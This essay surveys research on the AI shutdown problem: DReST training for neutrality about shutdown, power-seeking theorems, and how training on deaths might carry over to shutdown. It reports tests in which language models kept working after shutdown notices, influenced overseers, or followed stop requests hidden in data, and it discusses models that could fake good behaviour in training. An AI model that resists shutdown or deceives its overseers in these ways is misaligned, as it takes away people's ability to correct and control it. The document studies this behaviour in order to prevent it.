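An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists early shutdown. Resisting uses up one paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, and its only benefit is a higher chance of late shutdown. A POST agent has no preference between the two lengths, so it would give up a paperclip and get nothing it wants in return. Thornley argues that a competent agent would not do this, just as a customer who is happy to let a wheel choose the flavour would not bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

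Thornley uses this assumption and a version of POST that covers uncertain outcomes to prove that the agent allows the shutdown whenever resisting would make it worse off at some episode length and better off at none. He expects this condition to hold in almost all situations, because resisting uses time, energy or computing power.

He also derives a fuller rule for cases where one action is better at some lengths and worse at others. The agent scores each action by adding up its value at each length, using weights that the agent's actions cannot change. With equal weights, allowing the shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2.

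The proof does not cover every case. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the off switch because that is the most convenient place. In another of Thornley's examples, surviving an attempt to resist is evidence that the agent is powerful, so it expects 10 paperclips if it resists and survives, instead of 2. The fuller rule with equal weights then favours resisting by 10 to 4. Thornley replies that such an agent would do better still by resisting with very little effort, since survival would then be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, such slight resistance lowers the chance of early shutdown only from 90% to 89.99%.

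### A reward for varying the length

If an agent can observe everything relevant to its reward, some best policy never chooses at random, so ordinary training gives it no reason to randomise. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, therefore use a different reward, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same game many times in a series, without being able to remember earlier runs or tell which run it is on. For collecting a coin of value c, it receives

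reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

- i is the number of the current run in the series
- a is the number of earlier runs that had the length the agent has now chosen
- k is the number of lengths available
- m is the highest total value of coins the agent could collect at that length
- λ is a constant between 0 and 1, such as 0.9

The fraction c/m rewards good performance at the chosen length. An agent that collects as many coins as possible earns 1 at any length, so a long run doesn't earn more just because more coins are available.

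The power of λ rewards the agent for varying the episode length. If the agent had chosen every length equally often, it would have chosen each one (i − 1)/k times so far. The multiplier is below 1 for a length it has chosen more often than that and above 1 for a length it has chosen less often. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that has chosen long runs ten times in a row gets a multiplier of 0.59 for another long run and 1.69 for a short one.

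In the main example, a run in a small grid lasts 4 steps, or 8 if the agent steps on a button that delays the end. The best it can do is collect a coin worth 2 in a short run and one worth 3 in a long run. Thornley and colleagues measure two things:

- Neutrality is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it ranges from 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one to 1 for an even split.
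- Usefulness is the average fraction of the available coin value that the agent collects, counting only what it could have reached at the length it chose.

The table compares four policies over a series of 32 runs with λ = 0.9, ignoring any discounting within a run.

| Policy | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coin value per run | Expected DReST total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always long, best coin | 0 | 1 | 3 | 15.9 |
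| Long 80% of the time, best coin | 0.72 | 1 | 2.8 | 27.6 |
| Long half the time, best coin | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 32.7 |
| Long half the time, always the coin worth 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 2 | 27.2 |

An agent that could count its runs would earn even more without randomising. It would earn 36.9 from sixteen long runs followed by sixteen short ones, so the training has to hide the agent's history from it.

Thornley and colleagues present a proof that the best policy under DReST always has maximum neutrality and usefulness. The formula does not seem to guarantee this for long series, because the reward multiplier for a neglected length grows very large. Over 64 runs, an agent that chose one length 70% of the time would have an expected reward of 67.6, compared with 66.9 for an even split. The difference is small, and the agents they trained in series of 64 still ended up close to an even split.

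### Results in familiar and unfamiliar grids

Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of each coin. Each agent played the example grid 131,072 times. The ordinary agents learned to press the delay button almost every time. They were not rewarded for lasting longer, but they needed the extra steps to reach the better coin. DReST is meant to remove this survival pressure. The DReST agents pressed the button about half the time, collecting the coin worth 3 when they pressed it and the coin worth 2 when they did not. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

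In a realistic task, the designer may not know m, the most an agent could achieve at each episode length. The researchers therefore trained agents without dividing by m, in a grid where one coin was worth 1 and the other from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A score of 0.5 corresponds to choosing one length 89% of the time, so a large error in m can still leave an agent strongly favoring one length.

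Each of these agents learned a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, none of which was a rotated or mirrored copy of a training grid. The table gives average test scores over five training runs for two widely used algorithms, PPO and A2C.

| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
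| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The ordinary agents scored higher for usefulness than the DReST agents on the training grids but lower on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that randomising made the DReST agents less likely to overfit, or learn details that apply only to the training grids. If so, other ways of adding randomness might help ordinary agents too. The DReST agents were less neutral than the theory's ideal. In a single grid, a neutrality score of 0.75 means choosing one length nearly four times in five.

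The researchers also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written descriptions of a similar choice. Each prompt offered five options, such as pressing the button and collecting the larger coin. The training prompts used coin values up to 25, and the 1,000 test prompts used values from 30 to 55. When trained with an ordinary reward, the model always pressed the button and took the larger coin. When trained with DReST, it did so in 436 cases and took the smaller coin without pressing the button in the other 564. It never chose an option when a better one of the same length was available. This is a modest test of generalisation, since the test prompts differed from the training prompts mainly in their numbers. The model also needed considerably more training with DReST than with the ordinary reward to reach maximum usefulness.

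### What neutrality costs

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this approach sacrifices too much performance. In his example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and the agent can collect both coins only in the longer run. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a fully neutral agent does so only half the time. The neutral agent still gets the maximum usefulness score, because the score doesn't include coins it could have reached by choosing the other length.

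Thorstad points out that adding more coins beyond the button can make the loss as large as one likes. This is true of the number of coins lost, but an agent that splits evenly between two lengths still collects at least half as many coins as one that always chooses the better length. With more lengths, the proportion lost can be higher.

He compares the neutral agent to a person who refuses to pay taxes. The person reasons that they would rather have kept the money whether or not they go to jail, so they should not pay. They overlook that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise ignores the benefit of making a longer run more likely.

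Thornley had already answered a similar comparison, to a tax dodger. The tax dodger makes a mistake because he would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. A POST agent has no such preference for a longer run, so its choice is consistent with its preferences. This defends the agent's rationality but does not answer the complaint about performance, because the agent's users may well want the longer run.

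Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coin value would better match what people usually mean by usefulness. They chose a different measure because an agent that always took the longer run to get more coins might also resist shutdown.

On performance, Thornley argues that deployed agents would work toward their goals as if they could not affect the chance of shutdown, rather than choose their episode lengths at random, and that they could still make long-term investments. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now or, if it is still running, $3 in the next period. With equal weights on the two possible lengths, his rule gives 1 + 1 = 2 for taking the money now and 0 + 3 = 3 for waiting, so the agent waits. Cullen and colleagues leave experiments on this kind of usefulness to future work.

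Even if Thornley is right, the proposal involves some loss, because a neutral agent will not give up anything merely to keep running, even when its owner would gladly make that trade. Whether this loss is acceptable depends partly on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training, and Thorstad considers the existing arguments that they are likely to do so inadequate.

### From a delay button to an off switch

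Neutrality about episode length in a gridworld is not the same as accepting shutdown. A DReST agent presses the delay button about half the time, but no operator ever asks it to stop, and "shutdown" in these experiments means only that the run ends. To predict how the agent would treat a real off switch, Thornley needs the further claim that an agent that chooses lengths at random will not give anything up to change the probabilities of those lengths.

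Cullen and colleagues tested this on their language model with 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer raised the expected reward but reduced human oversight, while the alternative gave a higher reward at each episode length. The model trained with an ordinary reward chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, and the DReST model 47%. Thornley's theory predicts a rate near zero for the DReST model, and a model that had merely learned to choose at random between two sensible options would do so about half the time.

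In a June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Thornley, Cullen and colleagues reported a test that better distinguishes between these explanations. They used 500 prompts and two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As in the paperclip example, the model could choose an option that made a longer run more likely and raised its expected score, but gave it a lower score at every length. DReST training reduced the average probability of choosing this option from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. This is better evidence for Thornley's claim, because a general habit of random choice would have moved both models toward 50%.

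Those rates would still be much too high for a system that could block a real shutdown. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every episode length, so it may have learned partly to avoid such options instead of weighing their drawbacks. The models were also choosing among labelled options in a described task, and their choices did not affect whether their own process kept running.

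Thornley presents neutrality as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to make agents do what people want or to make them reliably averse to resisting shutdown. A neutral agent could still resist if it lost nothing by doing so. He argues that even a weak and unreliable aversion to resisting would help in such cases, because the agent would then lose something by resisting, and a neutral agent does not accept a loss to postpone shutdown.

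## Whether avoiding death in an episode carries over to avoiding shutdown

Most agents are not trained to be neutral about shutdown. They learn to avoid death in a game or simulation and never encounter an off switch. How such an agent would respond to one depends on how training on those deaths changed its network.

### What the network keeps after a death

At the end of an episode, a simple policy-gradient method changes the network's weights θ as follows:

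θ ← θ + α Σₜ (Gₜ − b) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

- π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t
- ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more probable
- Gₜ is the return from step t to the end of the episode
- b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the return the agent could expect at that point
- α is a small number that sets the size of the change

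Suppose a character stands at the edge of a pit and the agent is equally likely to jump or wait. Jumping kills the character and gives a return of 1, while waiting gives 10. The baseline is 5.5, halfway between the two, and the learning rate α is 0.1. If the policy has one weight for each action, a fatal jump lowers the probability of jumping from 50% to 39%. The next episode starts with the new weights, so the network plays slightly better than before the death.

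Without the baseline, the same fatal jump would raise the probability of jumping to 52.5%, because a return of 1 is still positive. Jumping would become rarer over many episodes only because waiting once raises the probability of waiting by more, from 50% to 73%.

The return adds up the rewards from one episode, so it would be the same if somebody deleted the policy's weights an hour later. Training could teach a policy to protect its weights only if its actions could affect them and its reward depended on the result. Neither condition holds in CartPole or an Atari game.

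In natural selection, an animal that dies young leaves no further offspring, so the inherited traits that led to its death become rarer in later generations. The animal's genes are not corrected and it cannot try again, whereas a policy can lose a character a million times and play better as a result. Evolution strategies, which discard variants of a policy that score badly, are closer to natural selection, but the score in the task still determines which variants remain. Natural selection itself could act on AI systems that copied themselves with variations. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes the argument by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that such "evolvable AI" might be dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence.

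### Instinct or means to an end

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue against fears of an AI takeover. In their view, intelligence helps pursue goals but does not provide them. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they argue that these systems had no need to evolve such an instinct, and that their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

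Zador and LeCun also point out that orangutans are highly intelligent but live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. This is evidence that an animal can be intelligent without seeking dominance, but it has little bearing on the drive to survive, since orangutans avoid death too.

The lack of an evolved survival instinct rules out resistance to shutdown only if instinct is the only source of self-preserving behaviour and training exerts no similar pressure. Survival-linked reward somewhat weakens the second premise, because every fatal jump makes jumping less probable. But that pressure acts on how the policy plays a character, and the policy's weights survive whether or not the character dies.

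The computer scientist Stuart Russell rejects the first premise. He argues that an agent rewarded only for fetching coffee will disable its off switch if the switch is in its model of the task, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead" (quoted in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*).

The arithmetic is simple. Let v be the discounted value of delivering the coffee, and p the chance that someone switches the agent off first. If disabling the switch delays the delivery by one step, the choices are worth

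- (1 − p)v for leaving the switch alone
- γv for disabling it

Disabling the switch is better whenever p is greater than 1 − γ, which is 1% at γ = 0.99. The reward has no term for survival, and the agent doesn't need a survival instinct for this to hold.

Russell's argument assumes that the agent chooses actions that come close to maximising its reward, knows what the switch does, and has some way to disable it. It also assumes that being switched off would reduce the agent's reward more than disabling the switch would. If the agent lost more points by walking to the kitchen than it earned from the coffee, it would get more reward by letting someone switch it off.

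In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad challenges the assumption that an agent has a single goal. An agent might value respecting people's wishes as well as fetching coffee, so what helps it fetch coffee may not serve its goals as a whole. Also, if a robot cares about people and someone urgently asks it to stop, the request gives it reason to think that carrying on would do harm. Neither point applies to an agent rewarded only for fetching coffee, so the disagreement is partly about which agents developers will build.

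Like the CartPole policy, a policy trained on a game usually cannot observe or affect its computer's off switch, which is a more basic reason it fails Russell's conditions.

### Why most reward functions favour staying on

Russell's example uses one reward function. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied optimal policies across all reward functions. They kept the environment's states and the moves between them fixed, and varied the reward attached to each state.

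Suppose an agent can go to room A or room B and stay there forever, or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave. The three options give 1, 2 and 3 points per step in some order, and the agent maximises its average reward, so it chooses the one that gives 3. There are six ways to assign the rewards. Shutdown gives 3 points in two of them, so the agent avoids it in the other four. With nine rooms instead of two, the agent would avoid shutdown in nine-tenths of the assignments.

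Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The rewards in any reward function can be rearranged among the states in different ways. Some rearrangements determine whether an agent that maximises average reward should end up in a given state or somewhere else, and in at least half of those it should end up somewhere else. The agent may still pass through an ordinary state, such as the middle of a room, on the way. But it cannot leave a terminal state, so to end up somewhere else it must never enter that state.

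They define the agent's power in a state as the average return it could achieve from there across many reward functions, adjusted for discounting and excluding the current state's reward. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to take whatever reward is there. A state from which it can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. Staying alive usually keeps more choices available, which gives the agent more power in this sense. However, the move that leads to more power is not always the best one. In one of their small environments, it is best for only a third of reward functions.

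Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man as an example. If a ghost is just to Pac-Man's left, moving left leads to a "game over" state, while the other directions leave thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's actual scoring.

The shutdown state in this model has its own reward, which the agent collects forever. In ordinary episodic training that reward is zero, so whether shutdown is best depends on the sign of the other rewards. If each room's reward were independently as likely to be positive as negative, shutdown would be best only when every room's reward was negative. The chance of that is one in four with two rooms and less than one in a thousand with ten. But rewards in a real task are rarely independent. A designer who subtracts 1 point for every step makes the reward negative in every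 room, however many there are.

The theorem also assumes that the agent follows the best possible policy and can observe every state in a finite world. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, so some rearrangements are more likely than others.

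Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the requirement that the policy be optimal. Their results apply to any retargetable decision-making process, which roughly means that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect it toward a different outcome. If more outcomes require staying on than shutting down, most settings lead to staying on. For a trained network, this still depends on a link between the reward and what the network does. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the prediction to learned policies only insofar as they optimise the reward function they were trained on.

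### A trained agent facing an unfamiliar off switch

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to supply that link. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they model as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. Many goals would lead to the same behaviour during training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent whose goal was the coin would behave the same as one whose goal was to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

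Krakovna and Kramar then place the trained agent in a new situation where one of the available actions shuts it down. Whichever action it takes, it can't reach any state it visited in training. They reason that training therefore didn't determine what reward the agent's learned goal assigns to the states it can reach.

Their proof starts with a goal that makes shutdown the best choice, then swaps the reward of the shutdown state with that of another state the agent can keep revisiting. In their model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. At γ = 0.99, a reward it collects at every step is worth 100 times as much. The table shows one example with positive rewards and one with negative rewards.

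| Goal | Value of shutting down | Value of staying in the other state | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown pays 10, other state 0.05 | 10 | 5 | Shut down |
| The same rewards swapped | 0.05 | 1,000 | Stay on |
| Shutdown pays −1, other state −0.5 | −1 | −50 | Shut down |
| The same rewards swapped | −0.5 | −100 | Shut down |

With positive rewards, the swap always turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. If there are n states that the agent can revisit often enough, each goal that favours shutdown has n such counterparts, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour staying on. This minimum is half for one state and 90% for nine. With negative rewards, the swap can fail, as the last row shows. Krakovna and Kramar therefore assume that no reward is negative. This is also the condition under which reinforcement learning agents avoid endings in practice.

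They list five other assumptions:

- the agent learns a goal during training
- the goal is a random choice from all those compatible with its training
- the environment has a finite number of states and actions
- the discount factor is high
- no state from training is reachable from the new situation

The proof also seems to require that the agent cannot reach the new situation from the training states. Otherwise, a goal that placed a huge reward there could change which action was best during training, and that goal would no longer be compatible with what the agent did.

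Deaths in training do not affect the theorem's count of goals, which would be the same for an agent that had died a million times and for one that had never seen an episode end. If the assumptions hold, an agent will probably avoid an unfamiliar shutdown whatever it learned about death. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect an agent trained with a survival bonus to resist shutdown more than any other agent.

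### Thorstad's objections

Both theorems count reward functions, and Thorstad doubts that such counts predict behaviour. He argues against Krakovna and Kramar that it is implausible for a goal to be chosen at random. He imagines a person who finds an unattended pet albino snake. The person could steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children or walk away, but the number of bad options hardly affects the chance of walking away, because the person can apply what they learned from experience with other people's property. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn general features, so one that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Such a system might also infer from related experience that it should honour a shutdown request.

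Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. One is that, even if agents did avoid shutdown, a tendency to preserve options does not show that a system would try to disempower humanity, since it might keep its options open to help people or save whales. This objection bears on arguments about catastrophe but not on the prediction about shutdown.

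Another objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless dream states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has more states than the rest of the world, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the example with two rooms, replacing the shutdown state with eight dream states would raise the share of assignments that favour leaving the task from a third to four-fifths. If this conclusion is right, adding Dreamland is an easy way to make agents stop. Replying that a sensible agent would treat all the dream states as one means giving up on counting states to predict behaviour.

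The second reply seems right to me about ordinary training, since no designer would assign rewards at random among kinds of sheep. It also weakens the theorem as a prediction more than the other reply does, because whoever writes a model partly chooses how many states it has.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, however those values could be rearranged. His example is a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of rearrangements that produce a criminal, but it doesn't make the person any more dangerous.

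These are strong objections to treating the counts as probabilities. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a similar view of results that rest on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment, though it suggests that such results predict more about agents with a chance of gaining near-absolute power. But Thorstad's own account of generalisation leaves open whether an agent will accept shutdown. If networks carry what they learn to similar situations, an agent trained to avoid "game over" might also avoid shutdown, depending on which features of death its network had learned to respond to.

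### What a network could learn from dying

The reward in the update formula is only a multiplier that determines how strongly an update reinforces an action. The policy does not normally receive it as an input. CartPole's +1, for example, is not among the policy's four inputs. Turner argues more broadly in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward strengthens whatever processes in the network produced the rewarded behaviour, and that these need not include any representation of reward or desire for it. Krakovna and Kramar cite the essay for the point that an agent may not learn to optimise its training reward. Training on the same deaths could therefore reinforce different processes in a network.

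The network might learn only to avoid particular cues, by moving away from ghost-shaped patches on the screen or pushing the cart when the pole starts to lean. It could do this without any concept of the episode ending. CoinRun shows that a network can rely on a feature that merely accompanied the reward. Thorstad describes another case, in which an agent trained to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. For a simple game policy, cue avoidance is the simplest explanation, since it is enough to play well.

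A network of this kind would not react to a shutdown that looked like nothing in its training, but it could still obstruct a shutdown by accident. If the operator's stop signal happened to look like a ghost, the agent might steer away from it only because of the resemblance.

**Continuing as a means to reward.** The network might instead estimate how much reward lies ahead and choose actions that keep it available. Many algorithms train a value estimate for this purpose, and an agent that plans can predict future reward from a model of the task. This is the agent in Russell's argument. It would resist a new kind of shutdown if it recognised that the shutdown would cut off reward and could easily prevent it. It would accept the shutdown if it expected no further reward, and might seek it if it expected only negative reward.

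**Continuing for its own sake.** Staying alive precedes nearly every reward in many games, so a network might come to favour it even when no reward follows. Marklund and colleagues study a related mistake in reward functions. They distinguish a terminal goal, which a person wants for itself, from an instrumental goal, which the person wants because it leads to something else. A reward function conflates the two if it pays partly for the value of a state, meaning the reward that should follow from it:

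faulty reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

up to a change of scale and a constant. Here β is greater than 0 and at most 1, and measures the degree of conflation.

The main example shows how much harm a small error in the reward function can do. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can move on to the goal, which gives a reward of M and sends it back to the common state. With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, always moving on earns about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the reward function mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 1. Under this function, always moving on earns about 0.21 per step and staying in the intermediate state earns 1. The agent therefore stays and gets a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

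In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained on a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. According to Marklund and colleagues, the function gave reward for reaching the rung because it included reward expected later. The agents could collect this reward repeatedly, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

A person who watches two short clips and prefers the one in which the character is still alive may do so because of what the character can do next. Marklund and colleagues prove that, when people compare single steps in this forward-looking way, a common method learns a reward function equal to the value of each state plus a constant. Such a function could reward being alive as if that were the purpose of the game. A survival bonus written by hand also rewards a means to the goal, as when the designer of a walking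 robot wants it to walk and rewards it for staying upright.

Marklund and colleagues also apply the idea to shutdown. Suppose a person wants the agent to shut down, and the reward function gives a small reward for each step toward doing so. The agent might then stay on indefinitely to keep collecting these rewards. They describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself, but the agent in this example stays on for the sake of a reward, although a mistaken one. Their results also concern what a faulty reward function favours, and do not show that a network trained with a correct reward would come to value survival for itself. That remains the most speculative of the possible lessons.

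### What each lesson predicts

The three lessons can produce identical play during training and still lead to different responses to a shutdown that no training episode contained.

| What the network learned | Reward lies ahead | Only losses lie ahead | Nothing lies ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid particular cues | No reaction, unless the shutdown resembles a cue | The same | The same |
| To continue as a means to reward | Resists if resistance costs less than the lost reward | Accepts shutdown or seeks it | Accepts shutdown |
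| To continue for its own sake | Resists | Resists unless the losses are large enough | Resists, even at some cost |

The lower two rows apply only if the network recognises that the shutdown will stop it and has an action that could prevent this. If either condition is missing, it will do nothing about the shutdown, and its inaction won't show which lesson it learned.

Some of the earlier experiments are relevant to these predictions, but none is conclusive. The hoppers that could see the remaining time threw themselves forward just before the limit, and the Road Runner agents died on purpose to repeat a level. Any preference these agents may have had for continuing for its own sake was too weak to outweigh a modest gain in reward. But training had rewarded those actions, so they are weak evidence of what the agents would do in a new situation. The lander that learned to avoid emergency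 stops is weak evidence for the same reason, because it had encountered the stops during training.

A more informative test would be to train an agent on ordinary deaths and then introduce an unfamiliar kind of ending, with a clear warning and a simple way to prevent it. Researchers could vary whether the agent could expect gains or losses from continuing. An agent that resisted only when it expected gains would fit the second row of the table, and one that gave up reward to continue even when it had nothing to gain would fit the third.

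A much more capable system's behaviour in training might be a poor guide to whether it would resist shutdown afterwards. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a policy with harmful long-term goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, so training would reinforce the harmful goals behind it. A system that valued its own continuation could therefore accept every shutdown in training and resist a later one. This argument applies only to a policy that understands its own training and can tell when training is over, so it does not cover a game-playing agent that sees only the screen.

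Even if a game-playing network valued continuing for its own sake, it would have learned that preference for a character in an episode. For the preference to apply to shutdown or to the replacement of its weights, the network would have to represent the program or the weights as something that continues or ends as the character does. The game's reward would not teach it to make that connection.

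## What tests of language models show about survival and shutdown

Researchers can tell a language model that somebody is about to shut it down and test its response directly, which they can't do with a CartPole policy. In several of these tests, models kept working after an instruction to stop. The episodes in which developers train language models end differently from game episodes, so the kind of survival incentive found in games may not explain this behavior.

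### How a language model's episode ends

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning is usually set up for language models. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The episode ends when the model produces a special end-of-response token or the response reaches a maximum length. The model typically receives its only reward at that point, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

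In CartPole, an early ending means failure, but a language model normally has to end its own episode to earn the reward for a finished answer.

Nearly all training software for language models sets the discount factor, γ, to 1, so a correct answer receives the same reward after 20,000 tokens as after 200. If γ were 0.999, a reward of 1 would shrink to 0.37 after 1,000 tokens and 0.007 after 5,000, which would favour short responses.

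Longer responses can still earn more reward, because a model that reasons longer may get more answers right. But the extra tokens help only if they improve the answer and the model then stops.

Developers also discourage long responses, which use more computing time. One method in the survey, ThinkPrune, gives zero reward to any response that exceeds a token limit, and lowers the limit over successive rounds of training. Another, LCPO, puts a length target in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it. A third, DAPO, reduces the reward more the further a response runs past a length threshold.

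The table compares these arrangements with a hypothetical survival bonus of 1 per token. It assumes a limit of 8,000 tokens and a penalty that rises steadily from 0 at 5,000 tokens to 1 at the limit.

| What the model does | Survival bonus only | Reward for a correct answer | The same, with a length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly after 2,000 tokens | 2,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Answers correctly after 6,000 tokens | 6,000 | 1 | 0.67 |
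| Reaches the limit without answering | 8,000 | 0 | −1 |

The response that earns the most under a survival bonus earns the least under the other two schemes. A model close to the cutoff does better by giving its best guess immediately than by continuing to think, so it has an incentive to finish before the cutoff.

Language-model agents, which work through a task over many turns by calling software tools, are often trained in the same way. For example, in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a single reward when the interaction ends and a reward of zero for every earlier token.

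Suppose an operator stopped such an agent halfway through a training task, and the program scored the unfinished task as a failure. The agent would get 0 instead of a possible 1, so training would favour actions that made such stops rarer. Recording the stop as a truncation would usually not help because, according to Yang and colleagues, nearly all methods for language models use only the reward a run actually received.

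This incentive to avoid being stopped would disappear once the agent had finished its task, because it would have no more reward to earn. Under a survival bonus, the agent could always earn more by continuing for another step. If ordinary training encourages language models to resist being stopped, they should therefore resist mainly while they have work left to do.

### Maths problems and a shutdown script

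The best-known test created this conflict. Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, which the models had to request one at a time. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

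Schlatter and colleagues then added an instruction to comply with a shutdown request. The rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when it was told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, offered a simpler explanation. When they told three leading models that allowing the shutdown took priority, and explained how to allow it, the models stopped resisting entirely. The models also didn't resist when told that they would be deleted after the shutdown and replaced with a more capable system.

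The second result matters because it concerns the loss of the model itself, not just a pause in its work. A model that strongly valued its own continuation should have resisted more when it read that the shutdown was permanent. However, the models may not have believed the warning, or they may have had a preference for continuing that was too weak to outweigh a clear instruction. The result is therefore evidence against a strong survival drive in these models, but it provides little evidence either way about a mild one.

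Thorstad draws on this reply to argue that the original experiment is poor evidence that future systems would resist shutdown when the stakes were catastrophic. He adds that the experiment used a single task in which continuing did no significant harm, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4. The last point holds only for the runs that explicitly instructed the model to comply with shutdown. Without that instruction, GPT-5 and o3 also resisted nearly every time, and an operator in a hurry may not have written the right instruction in advance.

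### Interrupting ordinary software work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested models in a wider range of situations. They took recordings of software work, cut each one off partway through, added a request to stop and had a model continue from there. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix faults in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, which sets tasks that agents carry out by typing commands; and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding assistants.

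The experiment tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each source. The researchers inserted each of six wordings of the shutdown request at ten sampled points, which gave 63,000 tests. The instructions identified a trusted operator and let the model stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or first check the request's digital signature. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance.

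Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. In separate runs on the two benchmarks, the researchers removed the trusted operator and the signature check, so the request arrived as plain text.

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | SWE-chat, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
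| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 0% |

Rates were higher without the check in 12 of the 14 comparisons. Across both benchmarks, they averaged about 12%, against 2.2% with it.

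Some of this may be sensible caution. An agent that reads files and web pages can come across text written by an attacker, which could include an unsigned order to stop. The researchers tested this by hiding a stop request in the data that agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks, where the right response was to carry on. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok 4.6 in 15, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. Fable 5 usually ignored hidden requests, often ignored unsigned ones and almost always complied when it could check the signature. This pattern fits caution about unverified messages better than a desire to keep running, which would give the model no reason to comply with a validly signed request.

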